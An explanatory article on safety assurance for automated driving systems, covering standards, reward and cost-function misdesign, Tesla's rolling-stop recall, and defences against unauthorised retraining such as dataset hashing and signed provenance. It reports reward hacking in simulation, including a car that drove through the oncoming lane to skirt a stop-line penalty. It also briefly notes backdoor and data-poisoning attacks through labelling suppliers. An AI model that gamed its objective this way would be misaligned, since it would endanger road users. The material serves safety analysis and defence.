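# Safety assurance for autonomous vehicles: software faults, unauthorised retraining and access control in deployed fleets

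## What has to be kept safe in a deployed driving system, and how can it fail?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving of a vehicle within stated conditions, with no human driver needed. Several companies run such systems as driverless taxis. Waymo, an American operator, reports more than 200 million miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Safety assurance for these vehicles means showing, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for the road, and keeping that evidence valid as the software changes. It draws on computer security and on an older automotive discipline that dealt mainly with parts that break. It must also address the newer problem of judging software whose behaviour comes largely from training data rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

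The "stated conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed the system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) also includes the state of the system itself, including its computing and sensing capabilities. A car with ice on its sensors may therefore be outside its ODD on a street it drives every day.

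When an ADS cannot continue safely, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Stopping also carries risk. In an example from UL (2023), an American safety-standards body, a developer excludes snow from the ODD. Unforecast snow will still fall during some trips, so the developer must argue that the car can stop in its lane despite the snow and show that such stops will be rare enough for their added risk to be acceptable.

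### The parts in the car and the parts behind it

A Waymo car carries three kinds of sensor. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, gives the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Cameras detect street signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view.

Perception software turns these readings into a description of the scene, including objects such as cyclists, kerbs and stop signs. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many systems also carry a detailed map. Waymo uses its map as an additional input that helps in poor visibility and leaves the onboard computer free to process whatever is new. A map can be out of date, so it needs the same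 care as the code.

Developers disagree about how separate the stages should be. In a modular design, each stage is a separate program with a defined output, so an engineer can check whether the list of detected objects includes the stop sign. In a pure end-to-end design, one neural network turns raw pixels into steering commands, without producing a list that an engineer could check. However, the early industry's modular systems used separate programs for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, an arrangement that Waymo now calls unmaintainable at scale.

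The dispute is easy to overstate, because "end-to-end" can describe either how a developer trains a model or what can be inspected in the finished model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose training signal flows back through every component, but which also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that other software can check. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* seems right, at least about training.

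Waymo does claim that a separate onboard validation layer sets it apart, testing every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, argued that competitors who rely on a single end-to-end system take on extra risk, since a physical mistake cannot be undone. He has a commercial interest in that comparison, and the validation layer has limits. Waymo says the layer is itself AI-based. Its check against traffic law can catch a planner that ignores a stop sign, but not if the sign is missing from both the perception output and the map.

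Much of what determines the car's behaviour is outside the car. Remote assistance staff answer questions or suggest actions, but do not steer. They might, for example, confirm that a lane is closed. Waymo trains large "teacher" models on servers and distils them into smaller "student" models that can run on the vehicle in real time. It also builds a Simulator, which generates traffic for the Driver to practise in, and a Critic, which grades the driving. Inside the simulator, the Driver improves by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives rewards or penalties.

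A slower loop starts with the fleet's driving records. The Critic flags poor driving in them, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the simulator tests the result. Waymo deploys it only after confirming, under its safety framework, the absence of unreasonable risk. The cars receive a release, which is one identified version of the driving software, with its models, settings and maps, approved for use on the road. A release can be sent as an over-the-air update, which uses a radio network and doesn't require a workshop visit.

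The parts that have to be kept safe therefore extend beyond the vehicle. Someone who altered the Critic would change how the next release drives without touching a car. The Driver, Simulator and Critic are also all built from one foundation model, so a blind spot in that model could in principle affect how the system drives, the simulations it trains in and how its driving is graded. Waymo presents the common base as a strength, and it probably is one for efficiency, but its account does not make clear how much of the evaluation is independent enough to expose an inherited error.

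### Why a fleet is not a large number of drivers

An operator normally installs the same software release in all of its cars, or in all cars of one type, so a defect in that release affects them all at once, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car at a time.

A motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 83 years to encounter a flaw that appears once in a million miles. Waymo says that its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so its cars would encounter the same flaw more than once a week. These encounters can also happen close together. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a city, every driverless car on the road applies the same software to the same unfamiliar situation, and if the software handles it badly, the whole fleet will do so within the hour. Human drivers would also make mistakes at some of those junctions, but their mistakes would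 differ, and most drivers would manage.

An operator can reduce the effect of a defect by sending a new release to a few cars first, though two or more releases will then be on the road at once for a time. Uniform software also means that a correction can reach every car about as fast as the defect did.

### Four causes of unsafe driving

A *fault* is a departure from the design, in hardware or in code. For example, a software error might freeze the camera image, so that the car drives for two seconds using an old picture of the road.

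With an *insufficiency*, every part works as designed, but the design is inadequate for the situation. For example, a detector trained on clean, upright stop signs misses one behind an overgrown branch.

A failure can also start earlier, with a *wrong training objective*. The training objective is the quantity a model is trained to maximise or minimise, such as a reward or a measure of distance from human driving, and it may not match what the developers want. For example, a planner rewarded for smooth progress can learn to creep over stop lines. This can happen without anyone being at fault.

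An *unapproved change* is any alteration that did not pass the organisation's approval process. For example, an engineer in a hurry might retrain the sign detector on a new data set and send it to the cars without review. An unapproved change to a model's data, objective or weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is called *unauthorised retraining*, whatever the motive.

Fault, insufficiency and wrong objective describe what is wrong with the system, whereas unapproved change describes how a problem entered it. An unapproved change may introduce any of the other three, or it may even improve the system. But nobody can then show that it is an improvement, because the tests and approvals apply to software that the cars no longer run.

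Suppose a bystander films a driverless car slowing at a stop sign and then rolling through it. The frozen image, the overgrown branch, the reward for smooth progress and the hurried engineer would each produce the same film. The car may also have been right to continue, if a police officer out of frame was waving traffic through.

The insufficiency is hard to rule out because a detector can meet its specification and still miss signs. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through the example of a stop-sign detector for the British standards body BSI. The detector must identify a sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and must place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds. At an assumed ten frames a second,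 that is about 57 frames, and the detector may miss the sign in about three of them.

Three scattered missed frames do no harm. But over many signs, a detector that found nineteen out of twenty signs in every frame and the twentieth in none would also score 95%. Hawkins starts from a permitted, nonzero number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which is what matters on the street, and derives the frame figure using assumptions about frame rate, decision-making and braking. A developer cannot simply make the detector more sensitive, because a car that brakes for a nonexistent sign risks being hit from behind. Hawkins therefore sets a separate limit on false detections.

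To separate the explanations, investigators need records from inside the system. Sensor recordings show whether the sign was in view, the perception output shows whether the software registered it, and the planner's output shows whether the planned trajectory crossed the stop line anyway. A pure end-to-end design may not have a separate perception output. Engineers can also replay the recorded scene through the approved release. If that release stops, the cause is more likely to be a hardware or timing fault, or the car was running something other than the approved release. But a badly chosen objective that passed review and one that nobody reviewed can leave identical records in the vehicle. Investigators can tell these apart only through provenance, a verifiable record of the data, code, settings and people that produced the model.

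### What five standards cover

The ISO documents require the absence of unreasonable risk, and no engineering standard requires zero risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. That is a judgement, so the developer has to set a numerical acceptance criterion. ISO gives the example of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, but does not specify X.

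Regulators use the phrase too. According to UN News (2026), the United Nations rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to demonstrate that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft also included the principle that an ADS must perform at least at the level of "a competent and careful human driver".

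ISO 26262 is the long-standing standard for functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware failures and systematic ones such as coding errors, and it assumes the intended function is safe when it works correctly. Of the four causes, it addresses faults.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses what that assumption leaves out. It covers insufficiencies in a system's specification or performance. Its scope includes remote assistance where it can lead to hazards, but excludes cybersecurity threats. A wrong training objective fits best here, as an insufficient specification, though this is an interpretation the standard does not spell out. ISO's examples concern following distances and uncommon road signs, not reward functions.

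ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning. It prescribes processes but not specific technologies. It covers unapproved changes that are attacks.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI elements in a vehicle, so it covers both faults and insufficiencies in learned components. Its clauses on deriving safety requirements for a model are relevant when a model is given the wrong objective, and its clauses on retraining, re-validation and re-approval provide a baseline for assessing unapproved changes. It covers interactions between the AI in the vehicle and AI elements outside it, but not the development of those outside elements.

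UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), has the widest scope. It applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, and it covers defective hardware and software, biased training data, inaccurate simulators, software updates, and offboard functions that help control the car. It addresses all four causes, but with two large gaps. It includes a general requirement for a security plan but leaves out the details of information security, and it does not cover whether driving by a remote human operator is safe.

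UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top-level claim might be that the car responds safely to stop signs throughout its ODD. Narrower claims about the detector, the planner and the brakes support it, and each needs evidence such as test results or field data. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, favour a version that also records "defeaters", which are objections that would invalidate a claim unless somebody answers them or openly accepts the remaining risk. An objection to the stop-sign claim might be that no test included a sign behind a branch.

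The same paper, which has an author at the British end-to-end developer Wayve, concedes that compliance with standards can hardly support the argument for such designs by itself, because validated standards for them are lacking. It also notes that engineers sometimes write these arguments to document decisions already made.

These standards fit unapproved changes least well, especially when an employee with legitimate access makes one in good faith. ISO 26262 covers such a change only if it introduces a fault. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate alterations from its definition of misuse, and a well-meant shortcut is hard to class as an attack. UL 4600 calls for the safety case to cover updates, but a safety case describes the approved release, so it can remain coherent while the cars run a different one.

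## How can a driving objective be wrong when nobody has tampered with it?

Training and planning software optimises the formula it is given, even if that formula does not capture what its writers intended. An objective can therefore be wrong even though it passed every approval the organisation requires. Engineers write objectives into a driving system in three main places: the loss that trains a model to copy human driving, the reward in reinforcement learning, and the cost function a planner uses to compare possible paths.

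### Three formulas and how each fails

Imitation learning starts from records of people driving. For each recorded situation oᵢ the data contain the path yᵢ that the human took, and training adjusts the model's weights θ until its own path, π(oᵢ), lies close to it. In a simple version the developers minimise the average squared distance:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖yᵢ − π(oᵢ)‖²

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which other measures of discrepancy can replace the squared distance. The formula contains no traffic law. If most drivers in the records roll through a stop sign at an empty junction at walking pace, a model that does the same scores better than one that stops fully. Distance is also a crude measure of error. If the human driver stopped exactly at the line, a path that ends one metre short of it has the same error as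 a path that ends one metre beyond it, on the pedestrian crossing.

A driving model trained by imitation is weakest in situations that its training records rarely cover. Gao, Chen and colleagues note in *RAD* (2025) that driving records consist mostly of ordinary driving, so a model trained on them can lack sensitivity to events such as collisions. Small errors then carry the car into positions that good drivers seldom reach. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared two versions of a model called DrivoR by starting them near the edge of the road. The version trained by imitation steered too little and drifted off the road. The version trained by self-play, in which copies of a model drive among one another in simulation, slowed down and returned to its lane.

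In reinforcement learning the developers maximise the expected sum of rewards over a trip:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive moments, and γ is a discount, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Because all the rewards are added together, enough progress can outweigh danger. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an example. The researchers first set a high reward for speed, and the simulated cars accelerated all the time and soon crashed, so the researchers cut that reward. Later, the cars learned to change lanes to survive longer, but then switched endlessly between empty lanes, so the researchers added a constant reward for keeping to the right.

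A planner with hand-set costs gives each candidate path τ a total and picks the lowest:

C(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + …

Each c measures something undesirable, such as harsh braking or blocking another vehicle, and each weight w sets how much it matters. One priority can override another in a situation nobody considered. Suppose a planner gives waiting a penalty of 6 times the estimated probability of blocking a vehicle, and gives moving off when the car ought to wait a fixed penalty of 2. At an estimate of 10%, the penalty for waiting is 0.6 and the car waits. If a new prediction model raises the estimate to 90%, the penalty for waiting rises to 5.4 and the car moves off, although nobody has changed the weights.

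The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, has received reports of similar problems from Waymo. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a change in prediction led cars to move off from stopped school buses to avoid impeding them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists a wrong priority among the reasons cars entered freeway construction zones. Neither filing describes how the software represented these priorities, so weighted costs are only one possible explanation.

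### Eight tests for a reward

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight tests for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. The tests also work on cost functions, because a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. The team studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to their authors for information the papers left out. They treat failure on any of the first four tests below as a flaw in the reward, and failure on any of the other four as a warning.

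| Test | What it asks | What Knox and colleagues found or gave as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Clearly so in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | Does it rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 testable rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | At what crash rate do driving and parking score the same? | None of the 9 required driving safer than a drunk teenager's |
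| Learnable loophole | Does bad behaviour raise the score? | No catastrophic cases, but a racing agent clung to the track centre |
| Missing attribute | Does the reward leave out something that matters? | Without passenger experience, harsh acceleration costs nothing |
| Redundant attribute | Does it count one outcome twice? | Crash penalties and repair costs both count damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designers tune the reward by watching what agents learned? | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
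| Incomplete description | Does the paper state the whole problem? | Only 1 of the 10 detailed cases did |

"Shaping" means adding hints that speed up learning, such as a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty is often right, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues found no such guarantee for any of the eight shaped rewards they examined in detail.

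For the preference test, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well and crashes halfway to its destination. Most of the reward functions scored the crashing car higher. *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Jianyu Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019), as Knox and colleagues transcribe it, gives the car up to about 5 for each tenth of a second at the ideal speed and subtracts 10 for a collision. A crash therefore loses the car about as much reward as it earns in two tenths of a second of good driving, plus whatever it would have earned afterwards.

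The two rewards that ranked the trips correctly went on to the indifference test. Even under the stricter one, a driver would be acceptable with a crash rate about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. The papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe experiments in simulators, one of them a racing game, so they are weak evidence about commercial fleets. They are better evidence of how easily competent people choose such numbers without working out the consequences.

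### What a crash has to cost

Take a reward of 1 per metre on a trip of 1,000 metres, with a penalty of 5,000 for a crash at the end. Staying parked scores 0. If p is the probability of a crash, the expected score for driving is

1,000 − 5,000p

which is above zero whenever p is below 20%. The penalty looks severe, since a crash wipes out the earnings of five trips. Yet a car that crashed on one trip in six would still score better by driving than by staying parked.

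For the break-even to fall to one crash per million trips, the penalty P must satisfy 1,000 = P × 0.000001, so P is one billion, a million times the reward for a trip. Valuing deaths and trips in money can give a similar ratio. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, and cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million for preventing one statistical death. If a trip is worth $10 to its passenger (an assumed figure), a death weighs as much as 1.16 million trips. Even with a penalty this large, the break-even is only the highest crash risk at which the objective still favours driving, not a safety target.

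A penalty of a billion is difficult to train with, partly because training learns from samples. Suppose the true risk is exactly one crash per million trips, so that driving and parking are worth the same, and the developers simulate 100,000 trips. They have about a 90% chance of seeing no crash and measuring an average score of 1,000. If they see one crash, the average drops to −9,000. Neither figure is close to the true value of zero. Discounting can weaken the signal further. Most of the ten papers used γ = 0.99, and at ten steps a second a penalty one minute ahead then counts for about 0.2% of its full value.

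Very large simulations can help with sampling rare crashes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) puts the training of Gigaflow, a self-play driving system, at 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, which would contain about 1,600 crashes at a rate of one per million kilometres. But results from simulated traffic may prove little about other traffic. In the same paper, planners trained by self-play seldom crashed among cars that drove as they did, but did not maintain that record among cars following a standard rule-based driving model. This was true whether they were trained with a simple reward or a more complex one. A heavier crash penalty would not have exposed them to the kinds of traffic missing from their training.

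An agent crashes constantly early in training, so if the penalty for crashing is huge, the quickest way for it to improve is to stop moving. *DriveMind* (2025) describes baseline agents trained only with a penalty for collisions, and one of the training methods settled on speeds near zero. Another baseline, with large safety penalties and a reward for smoothness, drove comfortably but often too cautiously. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a bonus for each moment without a collision among the reward terms in use, but this does not get the car moving either, because a parked car also earns the bonus.

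Researchers sometimes defend lenient penalties on these grounds. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. That seems better, because the leniency then ends with training instead of remaining in the definition of good driving.

However the crash penalty is set, the designers must still decide what counts as a crash. If the formula penalises only contact, passing a cyclist at ten centimetres scores the same as passing at two metres. A penalty of a billion points for contact would make the car avoid contact more reliably in the situations it has practised, but a near miss would still score as a success unless the designers added a term for clearance, whose weight they would also have to choose.

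### Recent reward designs

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid tuning many reward weights. They first examined an older reward function, Roach, which scores a car on how closely it matches a "desired" speed calculated by hand-written rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects reward steadily. Lights in CARLA, the open-source simulator they used, stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the cars later stopped doing this, but the finished cars still slowed as they approached green lights.

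Their replacement has one source of reward, the percentage of the route completed in each step (RC):

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

The factors p lie between 0 and 1 and shrink the reward while the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. A major infraction ends the episode, so the car earns nothing more. T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. A route is worth only 100 points in total, so the car cannot earn an unlimited amount by waiting at a light.

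The results support the simpler design, but only when training is scaled up. CARLA's driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. With 256 samples per training update, the Roach reward scored 34 and the new reward scored 21. With 1,024 samples, Roach's score fell to 2 while the new reward's rose to 38. The final model, trained on 300 million samples in total, scored 64, which was 42 points more than Roach. A planner built on hand-written rules scored 73, but it had advance information about the scenarios that no existing perception system could supply.

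However, this reward also fails the parked-car test under the published formula. A car that crashes halfway scores about 50 − 1 = 49, and a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep T small so that beginners are willing to set off, and they point out that a complete trip without infractions still scores highest. No real car is certain to achieve that, so the ranking of imperfect drivers matters for safety, and under this reward a driver can take a great deal of risk and still score well. *AXE* (2026), a technical report for a driving competition, uses a closely related formula, in which a collision or leaving the road costs 1 point and ends the episode.

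Other teams train a model by imitation, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning to correct its driving. Gao and colleagues rebuilt risky, crowded scenes from driving records as photorealistic simulations and penalised four events, each of which ends the episode: hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the expert's path and deviating too far from the expert's heading. They report a collision rate one third that of imitation-based methods. In their simulator, other road users replay recorded movements and do not react to the car, so the result does not show how the model drives among people who respond to it. The four penalties also give a stationary car little reason to move. The incentive to move presumably comes from the imitation steps, which alternate with the reinforcement steps to keep the driving humanlike.

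That combination does not always work. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) warns that, even with an imitation term in the reward, fine-tuning can let a model drift until it performs worse than the imitation model it started from. Leaving imitation out can also make driving worse. *PerlAD* (2026) tested a reward that combined collision, lane-keeping, progress and distance terms. Without the distance term, the model still learned to drive, but it was worse at behaviour that the written rules did not fully capture, such as obeying traffic signs.

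*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) lists the weights of a complete reward function. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart on average. It loses up to 1 + 0.1v points for a collision at v metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the maximum penalty is 2 points, which equals the reward for eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. The car loses at most 1 point for crossing a red stop line.

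Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations by one of their models. About 84% occurred because their rule for cars already past the line when the light changed differed from CARLA's. In the other 16%, the model had found a loophole. The stop line in their training simulator spans only the lane that enters the junction, so the car swung into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and incurred no penalty. Researchers call this "reward hacking", a term that Knox and colleagues dislike because it implies that the software is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed formula. Gigaflow ran very few red lights under what Sisask and colleagues believe was a very similar reward, so not every model will necessarily find a loophole in the formula.

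A single total reward can also hide a failure. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a traffic model seemed to respond well to its speed reward, but most of the simulated cars had stalled. The researchers found this by counting cars that moved less than ten centimetres per step. Yang and colleagues find that teams usually tune the weights of reward terms by hand, and that the total can rise because the model exploits an easy term. They recommend examining each term separately.

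They also note that some teams use a benchmark's score directly as the reward. A high score on that benchmark is then no longer independent evidence. One of these benchmarks is NAVSIM, in which a model plans once and the surrounding traffic does not react. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a model called EvaDrive has the highest score on NAVSIM's first version, 94.9. The same model successfully completed about 40% of its routes on Bench2Drive, where traffic does react. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

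### Hard constraints and rule checkers

Ending an episode when the network takes a forbidden action works as a hard constraint only during training. The finished network has learned to make that action unlikely, but once developers install it in a car, no part of the network blocks the action.

A checker on the vehicle works differently. The planner proposes several paths, a separate program removes those that break a rule, and the planner takes the cheapest of the rest:

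minimise C(τ) over the paths τ that pass every rule

Once the checker has removed a path, no amount of progress can restore it, so the break-even calculation no longer applies to the dangers its rules cover. Engineers can also read a rule and test it on its own, which they cannot do with a neural network's weights. Waymo's onboard validation layer serves as this kind of checker.

The checker can choose only from the paths the planner generates. Yang and colleagues point out that a system that scores candidate paths while driving will pick a poor one if every candidate is poor. If every candidate breaks a rule, the engineers again have to decide which rules take precedence. Stopping, the usual fallback, also carries a risk.

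A rule against collisions cannot be absolute either. A pedestrian on the pavement might step out at any moment, and a car that had to rule that out could not pass anyone. Engineers therefore have to assume some limit on people's behaviour or choose an acceptable probability of collision. That probability serves much the same purpose as the crash penalty in the worked example, but it is set in one place, where a reviewer can find and dispute it.

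Traffic law is also awkward to encode. Drivers sometimes have to cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree. Jaeger and colleagues allow for such cases in training by letting a car break a soft rule to avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues note that laws differ by region and that there is no obvious way to convert between penalties such as fines and time lost in court. Other parts of good driving hardly fit a rule at all. Yang and colleagues give the examples of making a lane change look natural and yielding at the right moment.

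A checker is independent of the reward only if it does not share the reward's definitions. The map behind Sisask and colleagues' reward had the red line across a single lane. A checker built from that map would have approved the detour through oncoming traffic unless a separate rule forbade driving in the wrong lane.

### The rolling stop as a setting

Tesla's "rolling stop" is an example of a wrong objective that came from neither training data nor a loophole. The company introduced it in October 2020 in an over-the-air update to drivers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. FSD Beta was a driver-assistance system that required human supervision, not an automated driving system (ADS), but the case is directly relevant to how companies set driving objectives.

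Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with NHTSA, lists seven conditions that all had to hold before a software function would take the car through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping first. The function had to be on in the car's FSD Beta profile settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software must have detected no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition wasn't met, the car came to a full stop.

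Nothing malfunctioned, and somebody had evidently thought about the risk. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the function. A car meeting all these conditions was arguably safer than many people who roll through stop signs, but the conditions relied on the software detecting everyone nearby. A full stop gives a driver time to notice what he or she has missed, and the function skipped the stop when the software had detected nobody.

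Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January, fifteen months after the release, to recall 53,822 vehicles. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the recall as proactive, but the two meetings just before the decision give some reason to doubt that. The remedy was another over-the-air update, which disabled the function.

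That was possible because the behaviour was a separate feature. If a model had learned it from human driving records, the developers would have had to change the data or the loss and retrain, or add a rule on top. A missing reward can also produce the behaviour. Sisask and colleagues gave their cars no penalty at stop lines, because the map did not separate stop signs from the much more common yield signs. The cars also had no equivalent of Tesla's seven conditions. The team reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car needed to interact with. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

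Tesla issued another recall in February 2023, covering 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta, for faults that included unsafe behaviour at intersections, such as failing to come to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023). It is unclear whether these incomplete stops were related to the earlier function.

### Adjustable driving styles

Researchers have since replaced the single switch with continuous control. Sisask and colleagues feed the reward weights to the model as inputs. During training, each simulated car receives its own random weights, so one avoids collisions above all else while another largely ignores them and keeps to the centre of its lane. They do this to fill the simulator with varied traffic, and they confirm that changing the weights changes the driving as intended. For their tests, they set the penalty weights to the highest values used in training.

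Other work fits a driving model to a person's taste. Yang and colleagues' system, Drive My Way, adapts to individual driving habits and to requests in ordinary language. It completed about 72% of its Bench2Drive routes successfully, one of the better results in their comparison, so a model can adapt to personal styles and still perform well. That overall rate does not show whether each style is safe, though. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises an earlier method, TrajHF, for tuning a model towards human driving styles without explicitly considering safety. DriveDPO instead trains the model to prefer the safer of two paths.

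A passenger's preference can reasonably affect how briskly a car accelerates or how large a gap it leaves beyond a safe minimum, but it should not affect whether the car stops at a stop sign. The rolling-stop function put that choice in a profile menu. Developers could enforce this limit by fixing the weights for collisions and traffic law and leaving only the comfort weights adjustable. They would also have to test the extremes of every adjustable range, including combinations of settings, because a test at the default values covers only one possible configuration.

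In a model like Sisask and colleagues', the input values matter as much to safety as the network. Setting the collision weight, one of those inputs, to zero would turn a careful driver into one trained to disregard crashes, without changing any of the network's own weights. A release therefore has to record and lock the input values, since comparing the network files alone would not reveal a change to them.

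## How could a model be retrained without authority, and what would reveal it?

Before a driving model reaches a car, developers collect and label data, train the model, evaluate it and package it into a release. At each stage, people inside and outside the company can change how the car will drive.

| Stage | What could change | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Misleading scenes enter the driving records | A supplier of recordings, or an outsider who stages scenes or plants files |
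| Labelling | Objects or correct actions get the wrong label | A labelling firm or one of its workers |
| Training | The run uses other data, other reward weights or another starting model | A hurried engineer, a malicious insider, a model supplier or someone with stolen access |
| Evaluation | Failed tests disappear, or the pass mark moves | An engineer facing a deadline, or a malicious insider |
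| Packaging | Another model replaces the approved one | A malicious insider, or someone with stolen access |

The hurried engineer is probably the most common of these, since skipping a review takes neither skill nor ill will. Suppliers matter because much of the work happens outside the company. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker at an outside labelling firm who can alter the data but knows nothing about the training method. They note that two public driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, credit the labelling company Scale AI, and that a third used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. According to *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026), developers also often adapt openly published world models, which predict how a traffic scene will develop.

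Retraining on planted data is hard to classify as authorised or unauthorised. Someone who approves a dataset of a million clips has not watched them all, so they approve a planted clip along with the rest. The retraining is then formally authorised, although nobody at the company chose to teach the model what it learns from that clip.

### The defences, in order

The first defence is to give each dataset a version number and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anything in the file changes. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026), which concerns language models, proposes entering the hashes in an append-only log before training starts. Nobody can then swap the data and rewrite the history to match. Hashing doesn't reveal a clip that someone planted beforehand, because the fingerprint is computed with the clip already in the data.

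The objective and configuration files need the same treatment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, lists reward and cost models among the components whose changes can alter safety behaviour, and recommends that developers version and trace model components. A second person should also review each edit, and staff permissions should prevent people from approving their own changes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification against software tampering, gives the example of a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, who changed it to redirect funds to themselves. A two-person review could have caught the change.

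Review achieves little if an engineer can then log in to the training machine and edit the file there. Developers therefore isolate the training job, so that it fetches only approved inputs and nobody can alter it while it runs. *Atlas*, a paper by three Intel researchers (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), describes a prototype that combines trusted hardware, which protects a running job from interference, with public-style logs of each step. The researchers tried it on two example training pipelines, which do not show how well it would handle a fleet operator's volume of data.

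The training service then produces a signed provenance record. SLSA supplies a format for this record and defines levels of rigour. At the first build level a record exists, at the second a hosted service signs it, and at the third that service is hardened against tampering. *Sentry* (2025) explains that a related framework, in-toto, records the steps of a software supply chain. Both frameworks come from conventional software, so model developers have to decide what a training record should contain.

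*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers a list for language models:

- the identity and version of the data, and how the run sampled them
- the training code, configuration and software environment
- settings such as the learning rate, and the random seeds
- the type of processor and its software
- start and end times, and hashes of the logs and of the finished model.

A driving model would also need its simulator and map versions and its reward weights, if the configuration does not already include them.

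*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one digital signature covers a list of hashes for a finished model's files, including the weights and configuration. If anyone alters a listed file, its hash no longer matches the one in the list. Where a model's driving style depends on adjustable inputs, this would protect those inputs too, provided the developers included them in the list. The vehicle can check the signature itself before it installs a release.

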